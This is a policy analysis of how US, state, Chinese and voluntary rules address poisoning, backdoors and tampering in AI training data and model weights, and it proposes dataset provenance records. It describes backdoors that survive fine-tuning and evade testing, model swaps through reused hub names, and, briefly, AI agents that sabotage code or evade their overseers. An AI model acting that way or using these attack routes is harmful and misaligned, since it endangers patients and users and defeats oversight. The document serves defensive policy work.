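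The Pentagon has paused part of CMMC, the programme that would check compliance. Phase II, which would have made outside assessments much more common, was due to start on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July to review the burden on contractors. Phase I's self-assessments stayed in place, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). In late October the task force running the review was still outlining short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)). If the framework were released now, many contractors would assess their own compliance with it.

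Kraus warned in February that the Pentagon might carry out some of the NDAA's safety provisions less cautiously than Congress intended. The department's AI strategy directs officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". But Kraus thought the Pentagon and Congress agreed on cybersecurity, so the delays may come more from the general push against paperwork than from any objection to securing AI.

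Two other sections of the act do not ensure protection against upstream attacks, though they can easily appear to. Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The ban depends on who made a model, so it doesn't cover an American model that an intruder has altered. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The guidance would address the threat more directly, but developers would be free to ignore it.

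### The civilian contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many federal agencies, has a new contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and the model handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

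The clause is mainly about protecting the government's data, but parts of it could help against a corrupted model. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor must tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. The government can also run automated tests on the model and suspend its use at any time. If an attacker altered a model during the contract and the contractor noticed, the seven-day rule would probably apply. It probably wouldn't apply to a backdoor that was already there when the contractor bought the model, because the model would not have changed, and the government's tests would be unlikely to include the input that triggers the backdoor.

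An earlier draft assigned duties to subcontractors by role, such as developing the model. The final version passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had lobbied for this approach, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The approach is sensible for confidentiality, since a company that never receives government records cannot leak them. But it works badly for integrity, because an attacker who alters an open-weight model's files can affect every agency that uses them, even if the model's developer never sees a government record.

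GSA also distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones. Contractors do not have to pass on the clause's foreign-control requirements for fully open models, but they do for open-weight models. The definitions could be useful in a rule on provenance, because outsiders can search a fully open model's published training data for planted documents. But GSA's exception does not depend on whether anyone has searched the data.

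### California and New York

State law covers developers whether or not they sell to the government. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

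Each of these developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The word "modification" explicitly covers integrity, which the EU Code's Commitment 6 does not explicitly address. "Internal" includes employees, though "unauthorized" may not cover an employee who misuses legitimate access.

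SB 53 sets no minimum standard for this security, but developers have to follow the practices they choose for themselves. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. For example, a developer that lets one person approve a change to its weights breaks the law only if it promised that two people would approve every change. Developers can also redact their frameworks to protect their security, so the public may not know which promises they made.

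SB 53's security duty covers only unreleased weights, so, like the EU Code's, it ends when a developer publishes the model. After that, SB 53 does not require the developer to provide hashes or watch for altered copies. The duty also leaves out training data. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their datasets, but not to check them for tampering.

Hugging Face, research groups that publish datasets and most companies that fine-tune other people's models do not have to publish a framework that describes their security. A well-funded start-up that has trained a very large model but does not yet have much revenue can also be exempt, though it would still have some duties to publish information and report incidents to the state.

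New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed in 2025 required protections against "unauthorized access to, or misuse of" powerful models. After amendments in 2026, the law largely follows California's thresholds and its wording on unreleased weights, so it now covers modification too. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For upstream attacks, the law mostly adds a second enforcer of the duty California already imposes.

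| Question | NDAA, section 1513 | GSA clause | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apply to the organisation attacked? | Only if it has an AI agreement with the Pentagon | Only contractors, and subcontractors that handle government data | Only the largest developers |
| Does it name the asset? | Weights, code and development data | Language models and government data | Unreleased weights |
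| Does it protect integrity? | Yes | Partly, through notice of harmful changes | Yes, for unreleased weights |
| Is it binding, and from when? | On the Pentagon since December 2025; on contractors only through future terms | Yes, where a contract includes it, from October 2026 | SB 53 since January 2026; RAISE Act from January 2027 |
| Must evidence travel downstream? | The Pentagon has to decide | Contractors must document their checks on subcontractors | A public framework, but no evidence about particular files |
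| Must anyone warn companies downstream? | The Pentagon has to decide | Contractors notify the government | Developers report some incidents to the state |
| Can anyone check? | CMMC assessors could, but Phase II is on hold | The government can test the model | State authorities can investigate and seek penalties |

### Federal preemption and pending bills

Congress could preempt, or displace, both state laws, but it has not agreed on how. The Senate kept a preemption measure out of a tax and spending package in July 2025, and negotiators left another out of the fiscal 2026 NDAA that December, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. President Trump then signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still binds developers unless a court blocks it or Congress preempts it.

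In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House proposed a three-year preemption of state laws as part of a wider AI framework (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the preemption would apply to state laws related to AI development. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate how developers guard models they are building, so the proposal would probably preempt them. If Congress adopted it without a federal duty to protect weights from modification, the only such duty on developers in general would lapse for three years.

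Congress had still not passed a broad AI law in October 2026, when Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill on the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill would cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights and training, and disclose any theft, sabotage or unauthorised access to their data or models. They would also have to report national security incidents within 72 hours and material vulnerabilities within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

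The Banks–Gillibrand bill covers integrity well because it mentions sabotage of data as well as models. But the accompanying security guidance would be voluntary, so the bill would do more to reveal attacks than to prevent them. Its $100 million threshold is also high. The four AI contracts the Pentagon announced in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, but a contractor that builds a modest product on a downloaded model would be unlikely to reach the threshold.

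The House version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA included a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), another Wiley alert, describes many of the programme's details as vague. MeriTalk reports that the programme would cover problems arising from procurement, and that the same bill would speed up the approval and deployment of AI models. Faster approval would leave less time to check where a model came from, unless the Pentagon automated those checks.

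### Procurement as a policy tool

No general federal law is expected soon, so government contracts are the quickest way to impose new security requirements. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. If it required them to sign their model files, some would probably do the same for other customers, because maintaining two release processes costs more than maintaining one. Crowell & Moring expects section 1513 to influence security standards in the general market because the Pentagon buys so much, but nobody can test that prediction until the framework exists.

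Contract terms can also change quickly. GSA published a revised draft in June 2026 and put the final clause into effect four months later. It used a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its usual purchasing rules before it completes formal rulemaking. An agency could use the same method to add a requirement soon after researchers discover a new kind of attack.

But GSA can rescind its deviation as easily as it issued it, and the Pentagon suspended Phase II of CMMC only four months before it was due to start. A company deciding whether to spend heavily on provenance records therefore has reason to wait and see whether the requirement lasts. Procurement is not always fast, either. CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 NDAA, and the Pentagon did not finalise it until autumn 2025.

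Procurement rules also don't cover many of the places where upstream attacks begin. The government has no contract with the pharmacists' association, and it does not buy TanStack from the volunteers who maintain it. A chatbot sold only to the public could run on a poisoned model without breaching any federal contract. A leading developer can also fall outside the Pentagon's terms if it stops selling to the department. Anthropic was not among the eight companies in May, after a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

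Small contractors may be unable to get their AI providers to accept the government's terms. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under an early draft of the GSA clause, that company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with every provision, even though it used the provider's model under standard terms it could not negotiate. GSA's final clause calls for "best efforts" from contractors in vetting subcontractors. This is fairer to the small company but gives the provider no new reason to cooperate.

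Procurement is therefore better suited to checks that contractors can carry out themselves. A contractor doesn't need a signed contract with the developer to record the exact version of a model it downloaded, compare the hash with one the developer published elsewhere, and keep the old file for investigators. Checks on the original training data need the developer's help, and a general law would be much more effective for those.

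### One compromised model, two users

Suppose a small American company publishes an open-weight model, and an intruder uses an employee's stolen token to replace the file on the model hub with a backdoored version. A defence contractor downloads that version and uses it to build an assistant that helps the Pentagon plan vehicle repairs. A private hospital downloads it to summarise patients' notes.

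The developer is too small for SB 53's framework requirement. Even a larger developer would not have had to protect this file under SB 53, because the weights had already been released. The hub has no duty under any of the rules in the table unless it also works for the government.

The contractor has an agreement with the Pentagon, so it would be a covered entity under section 1513. Future contract terms could require it to check the file's hash before using the file, which would reveal the swap if the developer had published the correct hash somewhere the intruder could not change. For now, older defence contract terms apply, which commonly require contractors to protect certain unclassified information and report cyber incidents affecting it within 72 hours. The contractor would have to report the incident if the backdoor sent such information to the intruder, but if the backdoor only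 made the assistant recommend the wrong brake part, the contractor could argue that the protected information was unaffected.

Section 1512 requires the Pentagon itself to have a policy that addresses model tampering. Its testers could examine the assistant before mechanics used it, but they would still have to find the trigger.

None of the defence rules applies to the hospital. Its main federal security duty comes from the health-privacy law HIPAA, which requires it to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient records. This duty would matter if the backdoor altered a record, but HIPAA's integrity rule would be a poor fit if the model left a penicillin allergy out of a summary, because the record itself would still be correct.

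Medical-device law might help if the hospital had bought the tool instead of building it. Manufacturers seeking approval for internet-connected devices must give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials. But a tool that only summarises notes may not count as a device, and a software bill of materials need not identify the exact weights file.

If a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs bought the same tool through a GSA contract with the new clause, the government could test the model and stop using it immediately. The supplier would still have no specific duty to check the hash of the weights it downloaded.

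If the defence contractor found the backdoor first, it might have to tell the Pentagon. None of these rules would require the contractor or the Pentagon to tell the private hospital, which could keep using the same file.

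## What voluntary standards and company safety policies cover

Security agencies and standards bodies have written more practical advice on poisoned data and altered models than EU or US law contains, but companies are free to ignore it. The better documents name the right assets and address integrity as well as confidentiality, so they pass the second and third questions of the coverage test. They fail the fourth because they bind no one. AI companies' own safety policies are narrower and deal mainly with the theft of weights.

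### Advice to buyers from eight countries

In October 2025 Australia's cybersecurity agency published guidance on AI supply chains with partner agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It updated the guidance in March 2026. The guidance is for organisations that build or buy AI, including those that outsource everything except their data, and covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. For most risks it includes a question to ask vendors. On data poisoning, a buyer should ask how the vendor knows that nobody has tampered with the training data, which the company that makes the hospital chatbot in the pharmacists' example would struggle to answer.

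The agencies want buyers to identify their suppliers and subcontractors, require an AI bill of materials and put security terms in contracts. They also want buyers to make sure that direct and indirect suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them. This goes further than the NIS2 Directive, whose supply-chain duty covers only direct suppliers. But buyers can demand these things only from companies that want their business. A hospital, for example, has no contract with Common Crawl and no leverage over it.

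Some of the technical advice would stop attacks that have already been demonstrated. The agencies recommend file formats that cannot run code, which would defeat malicious pickle files. They also recommend keeping a register of tested and approved model versions. A company that loaded only the exact versions in its register would not have received the substitute models that Unit 42 uploaded under abandoned account names.

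The agencies acknowledge that hashes and digital signatures can show that a dataset matches what its source published, but not whether someone changed the data before publication. The wrong dose entered the dataset through such a change. The agencies expect more from methods that would record every change to a dataset since its creation, which they say are still in development. Even a complete record might not help here, because the dataset's history begins when the crawler copies the page, and the attacker had already edited the page by then.

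Other suggestions deserve more caution. One is to train models on different datasets and compare their answers, since a model trained on poisoned data may disagree with the others. This works only if the datasets are independent, and many start from Common Crawl. The agencies also suggest pruning or fine-tuning a downloaded model to disrupt anything hidden in it, but they say only that this can reduce some attacks. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived three rounds of clean training, so a buyer cannot rely on fine-tuning to clean a suspicious model.

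The agencies also state that hostile actors are already poisoning training data. They cite other reports and describe no specific case, so the statement adds little to the public evidence.

Each organisation decides which measures to prioritise. That makes sense in advice for readers as different as a bank and a two-person start-up, but it also means an auditor could not find anyone in breach.

### NIST's framework and its unfinished projects

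NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the best-known voluntary AI standard in the United States. It lists data poisoning as a common security concern. It recommends that organisations have policies for third-party risks, plan for failures in high-risk third-party data or systems, and monitor the pre-trained models they build on. It also notes that recording where data came from can help with transparency and accountability, but it does not specify what the record should contain or who should receive it. A company could therefore follow the framework carefully and still be unable to tell a customer whether it had trained a model on the pharmacists' page.

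NIST has been working on two more specific documents. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It focuses on securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first of these bears directly on upstream attacks.

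The Profile was not close to final in August 2026, when *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) described comments from a January workshop as material for the "next draft". A contract that cites the Profile should therefore specify the version.

Some open questions affect how useful the Profile will be against poisoning. The draft gives each security outcome a priority from 1 to 3, and commenters asked NIST to explain how it chose them. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from an April meeting, lists options ranging from refining the levels to removing them. Another option is to show how far the AI-specific considerations differ from ordinary cybersecurity. That would help a hospital's security team, which may know how to protect a file but not how to judge what a model learned from it.

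Meeting participants also discussed the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses where AI seems to need no special measures. The phrase is reasonable for stolen passwords, but if the final version used it for training data, companies could reasonably conclude that access controls and hashes were enough.

NIST's other project is a set of control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of systems. NIST plans an overview and four volumes, on predictive AI, generative AI, the development of secure AI systems, and agents. In April it was drafting the overview and the volume on predictive AI, and it planned to continue the series into early 2027. The volume on development will probably matter most for upstream attacks, because developers choose the training data and their choices affect everyone who later uses the system.

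To write an overlay, NIST describes a use case, identifies the relevant attacks and mitigations, selects existing controls and then looks for risks that those controls miss. For the predictive volume, it takes the attacks from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST (2025) had already published. NIST assumes that AI systems will need largely the same controls as any other software. That assumption holds for a malicious npm package, but much less well for a false sentence in a training document, so a lot depends on how thoroughly NIST looks for risks that existing controls miss.

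The overlays could eventually have more force than the Profile. Federal agencies already have to use SP 800-53 to protect their own systems, and an agency could apply an overlay through the same process. The overlays would still be voluntary for a private hospital.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, developed it into the standard EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. Both documents are voluntary. Each has 13 principles, with requirements marked "shall" and recommendations marked "should".

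The code is more specific about the origin of data than any of the NIST documents described above. Because public training data may be poisoned and developers may discover this only after training, if at all, the code requires them to document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how they used it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection.

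In the pharmacists' example, if the association announced that its page had been wrong for nine days, a developer could use those two details to find out whether it had copied the altered version. It would search its records for the address and compare the dates, and this would work even if it had never recognised the wrong dose. FineWeb, a dataset of billions of pages, already records both details, so doing this is feasible at that scale.

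The code requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they share. Anyone who uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards. Developers and operators must also repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use. Repeating evaluations could reveal a clumsy alteration, but probably not a backdoor.

The code also gives responsibilities to "data custodians", those who control the permissions and integrity of the data an AI system uses. A research group that publishes a dataset might qualify, although EU law barely regulates such groups. However, the code is not meant for academics who build systems only for research and never deploy them, and the group could argue that this exclusion covers it. Since the code is voluntary, the argument would have no legal consequence.

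EN 304 223 is separate from prEN 18282, the draft that CEN/CLC/JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act. Following EN 304 223 does not give a provider a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

### What AI companies promise about their own models

The largest developers publish safety policies that describe when a model becomes dangerous and what protection it then needs. In the 2025 versions, the security commitments focused on preventing theft or leaks of the model's weights.

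- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in May 2025, required security for its more capable models that would protect them against most attempts to steal the weights.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security controls for models with high capabilities, and listed secure development and supply chains among them.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in September 2025, matched its security levels to the harm that could follow if someone copied the weights out of the company.
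- Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 promised to restrict access to models it considered too dangerous to release. For those with the most serious risks, it added protection against hacking and the removal of weights.

Many of these measures, like those in the EU Code of Practice, would also hinder tampering inside the company, but promises to prevent theft don't address the altered page.

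The word "sabotage" can mislead someone searching these policies, because companies often use it for sabotage by a model, such as an AI agent that deliberately writes faulty code or evades its overseers. An upstream attack is sabotage of a model by somebody else. The two can overlap, since an attacker might plant a backdoor that makes a model behave this way, and monitoring the agent's actions could then catch the behavior.

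Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and published a roadmap alongside the new version. The roadmap set a goal of keeping central records of critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or models. Such records could help show who changed a dataset or a training script, but keeping them is only a goal, which is weaker than a commitment.

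Companies revise these policies often, sometimes within months. A customer who relies on one should write the dated text into the contract.

### A draft standard that screens all outside data

A non-profit task force has gone much further than the companies' policies. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a preliminary draft of a standard for protecting the most capable models against the best-resourced governments. It is meant to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The name "Security Level 5" comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, but the draft covers integrity and availability as well as theft. It also lists a model's inputs among the assets to protect, because an attacker could use them to poison the model or give it a backdoor.

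Under the draft, a developer must hold all outside data in a separate staging area and screen it before moving it to internal systems. The developer must check for poisoning, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards and other inputs designed to make the model fail. The screening applies to training data, test data, prompts, code, images and anything else a model might read, so the AI Act's division between training data and input data would make no difference here.

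Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this screening reliably. They call detection an open research problem and write that the "best-available defensive measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Developers still have to screen and invest in research on better methods.

The draft is also inconsistent about human review. Its overview requires data to pass both automated detection and human review before it leaves staging. The detailed controls require human review only for data that the automated system flags or cannot process, and they allow reviewers to check just a sample of that data. Only the detailed version is practical for billions of documents, but under it nobody reads a planted page unless the software flags it, and the software probably would not flag the pharmacists' page.

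Other parts of the draft are stronger against tampering inside a company. Two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the protected models. Systems with direct access to the weights run only tested and signed code. Contract terms on supply-chain security pass from main contractors to subcontractors, with checks that extend to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. The limit on how much data can leave the systems with direct access to the weights, however, protects only against theft and does not stop poisoned data from coming in.

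Even this draft allows a developer to prioritize theft. Its requirements for physical buildings depend on whether the developer is guarding only against the theft of weights and keys or also against threats such as sabotage. A customer told that a developer "follows SL5" would need to ask which threats that covers.

The standard is voluntary, and its drafters don't expect companies to reach this level soon. They want leading developers to be capable, by 2028 or 2029, of reaching it within six months of deciding to. Contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the drafters note that a listing does not imply endorsement. The standard is also too demanding for most of the supply chain. It calls for a facility with no wireless devices and two locked doors at every entrance, which a small company that publishes an open-weight model will not build.

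### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

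*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees both.

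The controls in Mascellino's summary address harm a model might do to people. Nothing in the summary concerns protecting training data or weights from alteration. The controls could still catch a backdoor that made an agent break into other systems, but probably not one that made a model give a wrong dose.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed for these commitments at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold the first board review. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

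The companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so an auditor may be checking whether a company follows rules it wrote for itself. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety". A company could include data provenance and the integrity of its weights in that job, but the published wording doesn't require it to.

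The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino, and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms similarly.

The administration has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, under an executive order of 2 June 2026, but had not published it by early September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews cover tampering.

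### Whether voluntary rules are enough

Speed is an advantage of voluntary documents. The eight agencies revised their guidance less than five months after publishing it, while the AI Act's requirement to resist poisoning became law in 2024 and will not apply before December 2027. But some voluntary projects are slow. NIST announced the Cyber AI Profile in February 2025 and was still collecting material for another draft 18 months later.

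Expertise is a better argument for voluntary standards. Thiergart and colleagues could admit that detection does not work well enough, and require isolation and research as well as screening. A legislator without their expertise might have required developers to remove all poisoned data, which no developer can do. Technical bodies can also correct mistakes without waiting for a parliament to act.

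Voluntary rules can become law, or part of it. The EU uses standards to fill in the AI Act's general requirements, and Mascellino reports that the Accord allows for its measures to become law eventually. California already makes its largest developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, but this also gives them a reason to promise less, because the state can penalise them for breaking a specific promise.

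The main objection is that not every supplier takes part. The Accord's signatories are six large companies with reputations to protect and security staff. Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds many other developers use, did not sign, and neither did Hugging Face. Even if most suppliers publish hashes and keep good records, an attacker can choose the weakest one, which may be a volunteer, a start-up or a research group that has never read the UK code.

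The costs and benefits also fall on different people. A developer pays for provenance records and screening, but much of the harm from a poisoned model falls on patients and customers, who cannot see whether the developer kept the records or did the screening. Large buyers can partly correct this by refusing suppliers that don't meet a standard. They have no such power over the publisher of a free dataset, and a small hospital has little power over any supplier.

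Speed and expertise are good reasons to let technical bodies write the detailed rules, but much weaker reasons to let each company decide whether to follow them. This is especially true of inexpensive measures that already work, such as recording the address and date of each scraped page or publishing the hash of a model file. Screening for planted text is harder to make compulsory, because an inspector could confirm that a developer had done it but not that it had worked.

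## Writing a dataset provenance requirement

Once somebody noticed the altered dose on the pharmacists' website, a provenance requirement would have let investigators find out which datasets had copied the page and which models had trained on them, though it would not have prevented the change itself. To make this tracing possible, a drafter has to decide who keeps the record, what it contains, how detailed it is, who may see it and how long it is kept. Most existing rules were written to protect copyright or control content, so a drafter can't simply copy their wording.

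### Who keeps the record

The model's developer is the obvious party to bear a provenance requirement, because it decides what to train on, regulators already deal with it, and nobody else knows which documents got through its filters. But a developer can't supply facts that nobody recorded earlier. If it downloads a public dataset in June, it knows the download date but not the day in March when a crawler copied a particular page.

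Common Crawl, the web archive, already stores the address of each page it copies and the date of the copy, and FineWeb includes both, so a duty to keep recording them would add little work for the archive. A duty to check the pages' content would be unworkable for a nonprofit that copies billions of them, and might lead it to stop publishing.

Data vendors know where they got their material but may not want to tell their customers, who could then go straight to the source. China puts pressure on vendors through those customers. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654, bars AI companies from using commercial training data unless the supplier can provide commitments and supporting material on its source, quality and safety, which the company must review. Sherman's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) recommends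 similar "know your supplier" checks and points out that encryption and access controls do not adequately deal with poisoning. Supplier checks can also miss it, since a vendor could honestly promise that poisoned data came from a respectable pharmacists' association.

Dataset hosts such as Hugging Face see every upload and every later change, so they are best placed to identify which version a developer would have received on a given day. A law could require large hosts to keep the hash of every published version, log which account made each change, and preserve withdrawn versions for investigators. It could also forbid hosts from giving a deleted dataset's address to a new owner, because Unit 42 exploited the same kind of reuse with abandoned model names. Hosts can do all of this without reading the data or judging whether it is true.

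Each organisation should therefore record its own step, and the developer should be answerable for any gaps. If data arrives without a record, the developer could create one on receipt and mark the earlier history as unknown. A ban on such data would be easier to enforce, but it would rule out a lot of older material, because nobody can go back and record when it was collected.

Small developers may object to the cost. A start-up that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 of its own documents could keep the record in a spreadsheet. One that trains on a public dataset could cite the published version and its hash, and list only what it added or removed. Allowing these simpler records is safer than a full exemption, because the 250-document backdoor worked in both the smallest and largest models tested.

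### What the record contains

Five entries would cover most investigations.

| Entry | In the pharmacists' example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The exact address of the medicine's page | Find every copy of the page |
| Capture time | Day four of the nine days | Tell an altered copy from a correct one |
| Hash | The fingerprint of the copied text | Confirm that nobody changed the copy later |
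| Transformations | The filters and duplicate removal, with software versions | See how the page reached the final dataset |
| Custody | Common Crawl, the research group, the developer | Know whom to ask |

The rule should define capture as the moment someone copied the data. A dataset's release date is much less useful, since a dataset published in November may contain pages copied over several years.

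Some datasets, such as the image collections that Carlini and colleagues studied, contain only links. GB/T 45654 treats material that a company obtains through such links as data the company collected itself, so it needs its own collection records. This is the right approach for security because the content at a link can change.

Transformations include human work, so the record should log every change and the person who made it. A log of only unauthorised changes would miss a corrupt labeller, who is authorised to change labels. GB/T 45654 adds a useful safeguard by requiring that different people label the data and review the labels.

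Synthetic data, which an AI model generates, has no web page or human author to record. China's companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), or GB/T 45652, requires a company that fine-tunes a model on AI-generated data to record which service produced the data, the service's provider and version, when the company obtained the data, and an identifier for the data.

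A security rule should also ask for the instructions given to the generating model. In the subliminal-learning experiments, an investigator could have learned what to test for only from the instruction to love cats. A developer that buys synthetic data may be unable to get the instructions, but it can at least record that they are missing.

### How hashes show that data is unchanged

A hash list contains the hash of every document in a dataset. Anyone who later receives a document can compute its hash and compare it with the list. To protect the list, the publisher can hash the whole list and post the result somewhere an intruder is unlikely to reach.

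A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so a list for a billion documents would fill 32 gigabytes. A developer can store that easily, but it is a lot to download just to check one page. With a hash tree, checking a page requires much less data. The publisher hashes each document, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left, called the root.

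Suppose a dataset has four documents, A, B, C and D. The publisher combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another, then combines these two into the root. Someone who has only document C can hash it, combine the result with D's hash, and then combine that with the hash for A and B. If the final result matches the published root, C is exactly the document the publisher hashed. This check needs two extra hashes and none of the other documents. With a billion documents, it needs about 30, which take up less than a kilobyte.

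Neither method reveals anything that happened before the publisher computed the first hash, so a developer could verify every document and still train its model on the pharmacists' altered page.

Ordinary processing also changes hashes, so a web page no longer matches the archive's hash once a research group has stripped out its menus and advertisements. Each organisation therefore needs to hash both the data it receives and the data it passes on, and record the software that turned one into the other. An auditor can then rerun the software on a sample of documents and check whether it produces the same output.

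### How detailed the record is

A rule can require one entry per dataset, per website or per document. The EU and California require public summaries only at the dataset or website level, which suits their purposes but makes the summaries weak tools for tracing an attack.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose models must summarise their training data under the AI Act. Its stated aims are to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, let product makers judge how diverse the data is, and support research and competition. Security is not among them. Developers that crawl the web themselves must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. A small association's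 website could easily be left off the list, and even if it were included, the summary would give the collection period only by month.

In the example, the developer would not have to name the website, because the page came from a public dataset and the Commission's template requires only the name of each large public dataset and a link to it. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. The mandatory part of the template also excludes material that a chatbot looks up while answering, unless the model learns from it.

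*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. That was seven months before the AI Office could enforce the duty to publish them, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the count is weak evidence about compliance today.

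California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the period of collection, any cleaning or processing, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. Developers do not have to name individual pages. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into broad categories and dates the start of collection to around 2018, which would not help anyone investigate a page that was wrong for nine days.

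AB 2013 is in some ways broader than the EU rule. It has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, and it counts testing and validation data as training data. But it covers only systems for use by members of the public, and its definition of the public excludes a hospital's medical staff. The company that makes the chatbot for hospital doctors might therefore not have to publish anything, although the base model's developer probably would.

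The two Chinese standards took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45652 is the most detailed of these rules. When a company adds metadata to a document from a website, the metadata must include the address of the document or the page it came from. Companies must also keep batches of training data separate and label them so they can trace the contents. But the standard does not require hashes, and it explicitly requires the time of collection only for AI-generated data. Assessors using GB/T 45654 check for timestamps on data that a company collected itself.

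These are recommended standards, but GB/T 45654 supports the registration of public AI services, which gives companies a reason to follow it. Much of their content is aimed at keeping out "illegal and unhealthy" information, which includes pornography, discrimination and copyright breaches, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft of GB/T 45652, notes that the draft's concept of safety and security includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Drafters in other jurisdictions can adopt the record-keeping requirements without the content rules.

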